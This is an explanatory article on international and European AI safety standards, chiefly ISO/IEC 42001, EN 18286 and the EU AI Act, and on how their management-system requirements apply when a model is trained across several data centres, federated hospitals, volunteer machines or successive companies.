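# International AI safety standards and distributed training

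## Kinds of standards and kinds of distributed training

AI safety standards set out how an organisation should build, test and maintain AI systems to prevent avoidable harm. They cover topics such as managing risk during development, recording where training data came from, and monitoring models after release. Committees of experts write most of them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish international standards, while CEN and CENELEC publish European ones. In the United States, a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issues its own guidance. None of these documents is law, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives some standards legal weight.

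Most of the documents fit a single organisation that holds the data, controls the computers and decides when the model is finished. Distributed training, in the broad sense, covers other arrangements as well. A developer may spread one training run over several data centres, hospitals may train a model together without sharing their patients' records, volunteers may lend their own machines, and a company may continue training a model that another company started. Anyone who wants to apply a standard to such a model has to ask which participant should do the work it describes, and whether that participant knows enough to do it. The answer matters more for some kinds of document than for others, because the consequences for a company that disregards one range from a possible fine to nothing.

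### Laws, standards, codes and guidelines

A law binds everyone who falls within its terms. Most duties in the AI Act fall on the provider, the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that engages in a banned practice, such as social scoring, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Other breaches, including those involving high-risk systems, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Authorities can also order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

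An international standard has no such force. Companies adopt it because they find it useful, because a customer asks for it, or because an auditor will certify them against it. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, which describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records by which an organisation directs and checks its own work. A developer that ignores it breaks no law and may at worst lose a contract. Following it is also unlikely to count for much under European law. The European Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can, and agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN to adopt an ISO text whole. But the Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the AI Act requires of providers, and it asked for a new European standard instead.

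A harmonised standard is one that European bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, experts draft the text, and the Commission reviews the draft against the law. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who had asked how it checks AI standards and how open the drafting is, the Commission explained that after a favourable review it adopts a decision and publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Until that reference is published, the standard is ordinary technical advice. Publication gives a provider that follows the standard a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers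 only those articles.

A provider may lawfully ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then produce its own evidence that its system meets the Act, without knowing in advance what evidence an authority will accept. For a small firm, this may well cost more than following the standard.

For general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, the EU has so far used a different instrument, a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process organised by the Commission, which endorsed it in 2025. Signing is voluntary. A provider can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties, but it gets no presumption of conformity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in its recitals that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and that the Commission therefore no longer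 needs the power to approve them through a formal implementing act. The regulation removed that power. Ignoring the code does not in itself break the law, but Article 53(4) of the AI Act requires a provider that does so to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The Commission also issues guidelines explaining how it reads the Act. They do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means. But the Commission enforces part of the Act itself, so a company that departs from the guidelines should expect a dispute with an authority that can fine it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists final guidelines on transparency from 20 July 2026 and draft guidelines from 19 May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, an article on the draft guidelines, describes a passage with a possible bearing on distributed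 training. Where several AI systems form a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would treat the combination as a single system, to prevent anyone from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. The passage covers systems that work together in use, not several parties training one model, although a lawyer could argue for extending it by analogy.

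Voluntary frameworks have the least legal force of any kind of standard. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 gives organisations a shared vocabulary for risk and a list of recommended activities. An organisation can ignore it without legal consequence unless a contract, procurement rule or statute refers to it.

| Document | Issuer | Addressee | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
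|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems | None of its own; no presumption of conformity under the AI Act | Published in 2023 |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Organisations that provide AI systems, chiefly high-risk ones | Voluntary; presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act | Adopted in July 2026; reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
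| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the European Commission as organiser | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Voluntary; providers may rely on it to show compliance, without a presumption | Endorsed by the Commission in 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US federal agency | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | None of its own | Version 1.0 published in January 2023 |

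### EN 18286 and its missing companions

EN 18286 is the European standard that the Commission wanted in place of ISO/IEC 42001. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, and it is the first harmonised standard for the Act. It arrived late, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, traces the delay. The Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. In June 2025 the Commission amended the request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

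In October 2025 their technical boards changed the procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the whole set should be ready by the last quarter of 2026. A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members and others comment, and then a formal vote. The boards decided that a draft with a favourable enquiry could skip the vote, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Users of these standards may soon have to adapt to changes, since comments can be left for the next version.

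The enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 opened at about the same time. In autumn 2025, Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that the draft was circulating among the participating countries. The draft seems to have gone through a formal approval stage after all, because the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that this stage closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The catalogue gave a publication date of 4 August but still listed the document as unpublished, so that date was probably a forecast.

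At that point EN 18286 was finished but had no special legal effect. CEN-CENELEC expected the Commission to publish the reference later in the year (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin of 2 December, names the same decision and confirms that providers who implement the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish trade site Ingenieros.es. The Parliament's timeline also gives October 2026 as the month the standard "was published", which fits the publication of the reference better than the release of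 the standard itself.

"This standard changes everything", the two bodies declared in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. That is too strong. The presumption covers one article, and the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a document for "organizations that provide AI systems", which means that a hospital or volunteer who merely contributes to a training run is not its main reader. Nor can a provider rest its whole case on it. The Commission's request also covers:

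- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through automatic logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider or an outside body checks a system against the Act

All the standards on these subjects were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. For jointly trained models, the lack of finished standards matters most for datasets, logging and cybersecurity, because there may be no single participant who has all the facts about them.

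The Act would also grant providers of general-purpose models a presumption of conformity if they followed a harmonised standard, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one.

### High-risk systems, general-purpose models and the dates of the AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product that people use, with the model inside it. The strictest product duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment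 before the system goes on the market.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU product legislation in Annex I and requires a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices, toys and lifts can fall under this rule. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component, so a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated machine. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system remains high-risk even if a human checks its output, and human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems.

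A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems by other developers. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act uses this term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable general-purpose models, where harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole can spread widely through the many products built on the model. It treats the amount of computation spent on training as a first sign of systemic risk.

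These duties begin on different dates. European Union legislators adopted the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026 or, for products under Annex I, a year later. The recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and other guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The table shows the dates after the amendment.

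| Date | What applies from that date |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
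| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the areas of Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under the product law of Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The high-risk dates are fixed, so they will not automatically move again if the remaining standards are late, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. However, a provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have their own deadline in 2030.

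### Why the machines must exchange updates

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists largely of numbers, its weights. Training is the process that sets them. Take a model that reads chest scans. At the start its weights are more or less arbitrary and its answers are guesses. The training program gives it a scan whose diagnosis is known, measures how far the answer was off, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a small step in the better direction. For a single weight *w* this is usually written as

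new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a great many examples, and each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind.

Training is hard to divide among machines because its steps depend on one another. The common solution is data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes as the basis of most long-distance methods. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to compute an update to the weights. The machines then synchronise their copies.

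Suppose a weight in a model is 0.50 on two machines. Training on machine A's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on machine B's data would lower it by 0.02. If the machines don't exchange updates, their copies of the weight become 0.54 and 0.48, and the gap tends to widen with further training. This produces two models, each trained on half of the data. If the machines exchange updates and average them, both continue from 0.51 and benefit from all the data.

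Training over the internet is difficult because the machines must exchange so much data. A model with ten billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending one full set of changes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes, and classical training synchronises after every step, many thousands of times. Developers therefore long kept their machines in one building, connected by very fast links. Newer methods let each machine take many steps alone before it synchronises, and some cut the traffic by a factor of up to 500, according to Kryś and colleagues. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a language model trained over the internet in 2024, synchronised once every 38 minutes.

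An update also shows little about how it was produced. The recipient gets a long list of numbers and cannot simply read off which records the sender used, whether the sender had the right to use them, or whether the computation was honest. This matters a good deal when the participants are strangers, but hardly at all in a single company's data centre, because the company can look up the answers.

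### Four forms of distributed training

In multi-site training, one organisation trains a model across several data centres and owns the plan, the data and the resulting model. The usual reason for using several sites is that few places can supply enough electricity to one. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. They name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way.

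Federated learning keeps the data where they are. A coordinator sets the training plan and combines the participants' work. It typically sends the current model to each data holder, which trains the model on its own records and sends back an update. The method suits hospitals, banks and other bodies that are not allowed to share their records with outsiders or do not want to.

Decentralised training runs on machines that many independent parties contribute, with little or no central control. By 2025, two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of around ten billion weights on processors on different continents. The models did worse on tests than others of similar size, but Kryś and colleagues were unsure whether this reflects a real limit of the method, because the developers had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. In the purest design, the machines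 coordinate directly with each other, newcomers join without anyone's approval, and cryptographic proofs replace trust. When a machine drops out, the others reorganise and continue.

In successive training, one organisation trains a model, and another later continues the training, modifies the model or merges it with a different one. The second organisation usually receives a finished set of weights. The two may have no contract or any other contact, as when a company downloads a model that its developer has released to the public.

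Writers on AI policy do not agree on these terms. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinating entity, called multi-site training above, and "decentralised" for training on community machines without such an entity. They classify training runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. xAI's Grok 3 had one party and one location, GPT-4.5 had one party and many locations, and INTELLECT-1 had many of both. They separate distributed from decentralised training because a government that wants to halt a run spread over three data centres can order the company that owns the run to stop, whereas a true peer-to-peer network might have no obvious party to order.

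The distinction is sound but too coarse for standards. A group of hospitals with a common coordinator has many parties and locations, like INTELLECT-1, but it also has a centre that can keep records and answer questions. The scheme describes a single run, so it leaves out successive training. "Decentralised" is also a matter of degree. Kryś and colleagues distinguish the server that combines the updates from the organisation that assigns tasks and monitors the machines, and a project can have one without the other. They found no training protocol in 2025 that was fully decentralised, so even a volunteer project is likely to have someone in a central role. Below, "distributed" keeps its broad sense and covers all four forms.

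### Four illustrative cases

The following cases are illustrations and describe no real company, hospital or project.

1. A company trains a general-purpose model across three data centres. It controls all three, and the updates travel over its own network. This is multi-site training.
2. Twelve hospitals train a system that helps doctors to diagnose disease. No hospital lets its patients' records leave the building. Each trains on its own records and sends updates to a coordinator. This is federated learning.
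3. Volunteers train an open language model over the internet. They use their own machines, join and leave as they please, and anyone may download the finished weights. This is decentralised training.
4. One company continues the training of a model that another company developed, and a third company merges the results into a new model. This is successive training.

European law treats the four cases differently, for reasons that have little to do with how the training was organised. The hospitals' system would be high-risk if it is a medical device that requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is plausible for a diagnostic tool. The high-risk duties would then begin on 2 August 2028, and the provider, whoever that is, already has a harmonised standard for the quality management system. The models in cases 1 and 3 are general-purpose models, and those in case 4 may be as well. Duties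 for such models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but no harmonised standard exists, so a provider that wants recognised guidance must use the code of practice. The company in case 1 knows that these duties fall on it, whereas in cases 3 and 4 several parties could each say that another is responsible.

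## Management systems for AI development

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both set out requirements for a management system. They describe how an organisation should run the work: who decides, what staff check and record, and what happens when something goes wrong. Neither specifies how to train a model or sets a minimum score for it. The approach developed in manufacturing, and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, spread it to many other sectors. It works best where somebody is clearly in charge, which is much easier to arrange in a company than among volunteers.

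### How a management system works

Suppose a company makes a tool that ranks job applications, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The company first sets the scope of its management system, meaning the products and departments it will cover. Managers then assign responsibilities. One person approves the training data, another decides when a new version is ready, and a board member has overall responsibility. Next, the staff identify what could go wrong. For instance, the tool might rank women too low because the company trained it on past hiring decisions. For each serious risk, they choose a control, a measure that reduces the risk or reveals it in time. Here, the control could be a rule that nobody releases a new version until a test has compared how it ranks men and women.

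Each test leaves a record, such as a dated report with the name of the person who approved it. An auditor who had no part in the work can later use these records to check whether staff followed the rule. If the auditor finds reports for only seven of the ten versions the company released last year, the three missing reports are a nonconformity, the usual term for a failure to meet a requirement. The company tests the other three versions at once, but it must also find the cause. If engineers could release a version without filing a report, the company changes its software to prevent this and checks some months later that the change worked.

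Only this last step counts as corrective action. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment in October 2025, defines corrective action as action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and prevent it from happening again. Managers then review the results and adjust the objectives or the controls, and the cycle starts over.

The auditor in this example does not have to run the tool, only to establish that the company carried out its test and acted on the result. Judging whether the test was any good is harder, and both standards leave much of that judgement to the organisation.

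### The structure of ISO/IEC 42001

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's other management-system standards. A company that already has a system for information security under ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore extend it to AI.

Under clause 4, on context, the organisation identifies its circumstances and whose expectations matter to it, then sets the scope of its management system. Under clause 5, on leadership, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns roles. Clause 6, on planning, requires a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks, and measurable objectives. It also requires an impact assessment of what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and society, not just to the organisation's own interests. Clause 7, on support, covers staff, skills, communication and documents. Under clause 8, on operation, the organisation carries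 out its plans and repeats the assessments when circumstances change. Clause 9 requires measurement, internal audits and regular management reviews, and clause 10 covers corrective action and improvement.

Annex A adds a list of 38 controls in nine groups:

- policies on AI
- internal organisation, including a channel for reporting concerns
- resources, such as data, tools, computers and people
- assessment of impacts
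- the life cycle of AI systems, from design and testing to operation and event logs
- data, including their quality and origin
- information for users and other interested parties
- responsible use of AI systems
- relationships with suppliers, partners and customers

An organisation chooses the controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with those in the standard's annex, and explains in a statement of applicability why it included or left out each one. It can also add its own controls. A hospital that buys all its AI tools, for example, can leave out most of the controls on design. This flexibility suits the standard's wide audience. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a catalogue entry for a draft European edition, describes the standard as applicable to organisations of all types, sizes and sectors, including those that only use AI.

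### The structure of EN 18286

EN 18286 has a narrower audience. According to the abstract in iTeh Standards' catalogue, the published version is "primarily intended" for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. The October 2025 draft does not include that sentence. The clause numbers and definitions given here come from that draft, whose cover carries a warning that the text may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

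The requirements in CEN-CENELEC's draft again run from clause 4 to clause 10, but they start with the provider's legal obligations. Clause 4 requires the provider to identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems, set the scope and write a strategy for meeting those requirements. Its documentation must be in an official language of the EU and suitable for auditors. Clause 5, on management responsibility, requires top management to set a quality policy and provide the resources for it. The provider must also make one role accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that reduce risk.

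Clause 6, on planning, covers risks to the management system itself, such as a shortage of experts or dependence on information from other parties. Such dependence could matter a great deal in distributed training. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and communication, including communication with authorities. Clause 8 is titled "Product realization", a quality management term for the work that turns a plan into a product. It covers the provider's work from defining the intended purpose through design, testing and data management to the technical documentation. Clause 9, on operation and control, covers deployment, suppliers, changes, monitoring and serious incidents. Clause 10 covers evaluation and improvement.

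An annex to the draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001:

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Context and scope | Clause 4 | Clauses 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | No counterpart | Clause 4.4 |
| Leadership | Clause 5 | Clause 5 |
| Planning | Clause 6 | Clause 6 |
| Support | Clause 7 | Clause 7; documents in clause 4.5 |
| Building the system | Clause 8 | Clause 8 |
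| Operation and control after release | No counterpart | Clause 9 |
| Evaluation | Clause 9 | Clauses 10.1 and 10.2 |
| Improvement | Clause 10 | Clause 10.3 |

The two gaps in the middle column are where the drafters had to go beyond the international standard. "No counterpart" is slightly too strong for operation, since the text on nonconformities in clause 9.6 of the draft comes from ISO/IEC 42001, and Annex A of that standard has controls on monitoring and suppliers. But an organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission, whereas a provider that follows EN 18286 must meet the requirements of clause 9.

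### Two meanings of quality

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". It adapts the definition from ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management, which treats quality as a matter of degree. The draft removes the word "degree" and adds "regulatory". A note excludes customers' expectations, which are part of quality in ISO 9001. A job-ranking tool that recruiters love therefore fails on quality if it lacks the logs that the Act requires. Smith remarks in a newsletter article on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, that this surprises many people who are new to regulatory quality systems.

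Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation chooses its own objectives for AI, within the law and in line with its policy, and builds a system to reach them. One company may concentrate on fairness and another on reliability, and both can be certified. The Act sets a fixed target instead, which is why the European Commission found, in its *General FAQ*, that the international standard does not fit the Act.

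The draft of EN 18286 lets a provider choose how to meet each of the Act's requirements for the system itself, such as human oversight or accuracy. The provider can use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a common specification (a set of technical rules adopted by the Commission), another standard, or its own technical solution. If it uses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and keep objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

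The draft has no equivalent of Annex A in ISO/IEC 42001, a list of controls from which organisations choose. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not permit "arbitrary decision making by the provider", and he gives choosing from that list as an example. "Arbitrary" is a harsh word for a choice that an organisation must explain in writing. Still, two companies with the same certificate may have quite different controls, so an authority could not conclude from the certificate that either meets the law.

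The draft of EN 18286 is less strict than ISO/IEC 42001 in some respects. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals, whereas the draft has no separate clause on them and only lists audit results among the information that a review "should" include. A channel for staff to report concerns is one of the Annex A controls in ISO/IEC 42001, but in the draft it is something the provider "can" set up. The draft also uses "should" for consulting people whom the system may affect. It is inconsistent about whether the provider must keep improving its management system, which clause 4.1 requires but clause 10.3 only recommends. The later abstract in iTeh Standards' catalogue no longer mentions improvement in the statement of scope, but BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*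 (2026), the British standards body's announcement of the published standard, still lists it among the things the standard covers.

### Certification and presumption of conformity

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and examine a sample of its records. The company must deal with any serious nonconformity before it receives the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate confirms that the management system meets the standard within a stated scope. Customers should check the scope, because it may cover only one department.

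A provider needs no certificate to gain the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, only compliance with the relevant clauses of EN 18286. As Smith explains, providers of most high-risk systems verify their own quality management systems under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. A product may therefore go on sale before any outsider has looked at its provider's quality management system. For certain biometric systems, Annex VII provides for a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body examines the documentation, checks proposed changes to the quality management system and returns for further inspections.

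An audit against EN 18286 does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, though certification bodies can sell such audits and customers who want reassurance may ask for them. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard would not create the presumption either, unless a reference to the standard were published in the Official Journal.

### What EN 18286 covers in the AI Act

The limits of the presumption are in the standard's Annex ZA. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, the annex has the following content.

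| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(a) and (e) | Compliance strategy; choice of technical specifications | 4.4; for (a) also 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 |
| Article 17(1)(b) to (d) | Design, development, testing and validation | 8.3 and 8.4 |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1, if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
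| Article 17(1)(h) and Article 72 | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
| Article 17(1)(i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| Article 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| Article 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5 and 8.7 |
| Article 17(1)(l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1 and 9.2 |
| Article 17(1)(m) | Accountability of management and staff | 5.3.1 to 5.3.3 |
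| Article 11(1), first sentence | Preparing technical documentation and keeping it up to date | 8.7.1 |
| Article 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered |

According to the draft, the standard thus covered slightly more than Article 17. Arthur Cox's account of the October 2026 decision mentions only that article, so a provider should check the final annex before relying on the standard for Articles 11 or 72. It should also check the Official Journal periodically, because the presumption lasts only while the reference stays listed there.

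A provider that fully follows clause 8.1 still has no presumption of conformity for risk management unless it separately shows that its risk management complies with Article 9. The standard that would help it do so, prEN 18228, was still under development in October 2026.

Article 17(2) lets a provider adapt its quality management system to its size if it keeps the rigour and protection the Act requires. The draft does not cover this provision, so a small firm that simplifies a procedure has to justify the change without a presumption of conformity. Smith notes that the draft has no size-specific requirements, although the drafters tried to avoid anything unsuitable for small firms.

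The largest gap in EN 18286 is its coverage of Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. Apart from one sentence on technical documentation, the standard covers none of them. In its request for standards, the European Commission describes these as the essential requirements for which harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A provider with an exemplary quality management system could still have to prove from scratch that its product is accurate and secure.

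Annex ZA also lists none of the duties for general-purpose AI models. The draft's definition of a provider mentions such models only because the drafters copied the definition from the Act.

### Who counts as an organisation

A group of hospitals or volunteers can adopt a management-system standard only if the group counts as an organisation under that standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 defines an organisation as a person or group of people with its own functions and the "responsibilities, authorities and relationships" needed to achieve its objectives. The term includes companies, partnerships, charities and public authorities, as well as any part or combination of them, "whether incorporated or not". The main definition comes from the wording that ISO supplies for all its management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. The committee had little reason to change it, so it is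 probably the same in the published version of EN 18286.

Two further definitions in the draft make it harder for distributed training groups to qualify as organizations, although the definition of an organization seems to cover both an informal alliance of hospitals, as a combination of institutions, and an online community, as a group of people. Top management is the "person or group of people who directs and controls an organization" at the highest level and, according to a note, has the power to delegate authority and provide resources. The scope is a set of AI systems together with the boundaries within which the management system applies, which may be geographic, organisational or functional, among other kinds. A group therefore needs someone who can give instructions and commit resources, and it must be able to define the limits of its own work.

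A third restriction applies only to EN 18286. Almost every requirement in the draft begins with "The provider shall", whereas the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 apply to "the organization". The broad definition of "organization" therefore matters much more in ISO/IEC 42001. An informal alliance could meet that definition and still not be a provider, a status that depends on the AI Act and not on the standard.

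In the first case, one company trains a general-purpose model across three data centres. Article 17 does not apply to the model itself, but the company would need a quality management system under that article if it sold a high-risk product built on the model. It could also adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the training. The definitions fit well either way, because the executive board sets the policy and can order staff at any site to halt the training or return to an earlier version. An auditor would visit the head office and some or all of the data centres.

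A problem arises only if the company draws the scope of its management system too narrowly, for example by including the research division but not the separate division that runs the data centres. Under the draft, top management then means the people who direct the research division, and they cannot order the other division to repair a fault. The company can extend the scope to both divisions or treat the data centres as a supplier, since the draft's supplier clauses apply to services from inside the provider as well as outside.

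In Case 2, twelve hospitals and a coordinator train a shared model. If one hospital has labelled several hundred scans wrongly and its updates are making the model worse, what happens next depends on which organisation has the management system.

If the coordinator is the organization that runs the management system, its managers set the policy and the hospitals are its suppliers. The coordinator can refuse the faulty updates at once, but it can order the hospital to relabel its scans only if their agreement gives it that right. The auditor would start at the coordinator's office and would have access to a hospital only if the agreement allowed it.

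The hospitals and the coordinator could also form one organisation, as the words "combination" and "whether incorporated or not" allow. A joint committee would then be top management. To fill that role in practice, it must have power over part of each hospital's staff and budget. If every hospital has a veto, the one with the faulty labels can block the order to correct them, and it is difficult to see how such a committee "directs and controls" the organisation. The auditor would have to treat all twelve hospitals as sites of one organisation, which would make the audit expensive.

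Twelve separate management systems, one per hospital, would not be enough, because nobody would be responsible for the combined model, even though each system might cover its own hospital's records and staff very well. The first arrangement is the simplest and seems the most likely to satisfy an auditor. It also makes an existing system easier to use. The draft does not require a separate system for AI, so a coordinator that already follows ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, can add the AI requirements to its existing one.

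**Case 3: volunteers on the internet.** The model is again general-purpose, so ISO/IEC 42001 is the realistic choice. Many volunteer projects have a core team that writes the software, chooses the data and decides which updates to accept. Such a team can be an organisation even if it has no legal form, and its top management may be a single person. The team can adopt a policy, reject bad updates and publish a corrected version of the model, but it cannot make volunteers keep their machines running or delete old copies of the weights. An auditor could interview the team and study its software and logs, but would have little chance of inspecting the volunteers' machines.

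Management-system standards require an organisation to make sure that people who work under its control are competent and know its policy, which is hard to apply to volunteers who join anonymously for a weekend. If the team running the project treats volunteers as suppliers instead, it needs a way to assess them, which conflicts with letting anyone join. The team could perhaps check every update rather than the person who sent it, but it would learn little about the data behind the update.

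The standard cannot be applied if the project has no core team and the machines coordinate among themselves, because nobody sets policy or can order corrections, and an auditor has no one to meet. Although the draft is open to unincorporated groups, this project would still lack anyone with authority over it. Registering it as an association would create that authority only if the volunteers agreed to follow the association's decisions.

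### The dispute over procedural standards

Critics of management-system standards have long objected that a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still sell an unsafe product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, for example, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years, although the German firm TÜV Rheinland had assessed and approved its quality system. The auditors announced their visits in advance and did not test the implants. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted the same year, made unannounced audits compulsory.

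That company deceived its auditors, and paperwork cannot stop a determined fraud, but the objection also applies to honest companies. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires a provider to define limits for acceptable test results before it tests a system, but does not specify what those limits should be. Two makers of tools that rank job applicants could both measure the gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women. One might accept a gap of two points and the other ten, and both would have a documented procedure and a record that the tool passed. An authority could challenge the second company under other articles of the Act, but challenging its procedure would achieve little.

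Defenders reply that legal duties can be checked only if they are translated into procedures. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, argues in a statement published by CEN-CENELEC that EN 18286 turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified" and so gives consumers stronger safeguards. BSI expects the standard to help companies replace ad hoc controls with a systematic approach and clearer accountability. Neither is neutral, since ANEC helped to draft the standard and BSI sells both standards and certification. But the argument has some force, because an inspector can more easily check whether a test report exists than whether a company has followed an instruction to "manage risk".

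Clause 10.1 of the draft also ties the procedures to the product to some extent. It defines a quality management system as effective when both the system and the AI products within its scope meet the applicable requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A well-documented system would therefore fail this test if the product were unlawful. The test is weaker under internal control, because the provider applies it to its own system and products.

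CEN-CENELEC points out that EN 18286 belongs to a suite of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. This answers the objection in principle, because technical standards can define a good test. But the answer is weak for now because those standards are unfinished, and providers can obtain a presumption of conformity for their procedures but not for the accuracy of their products.

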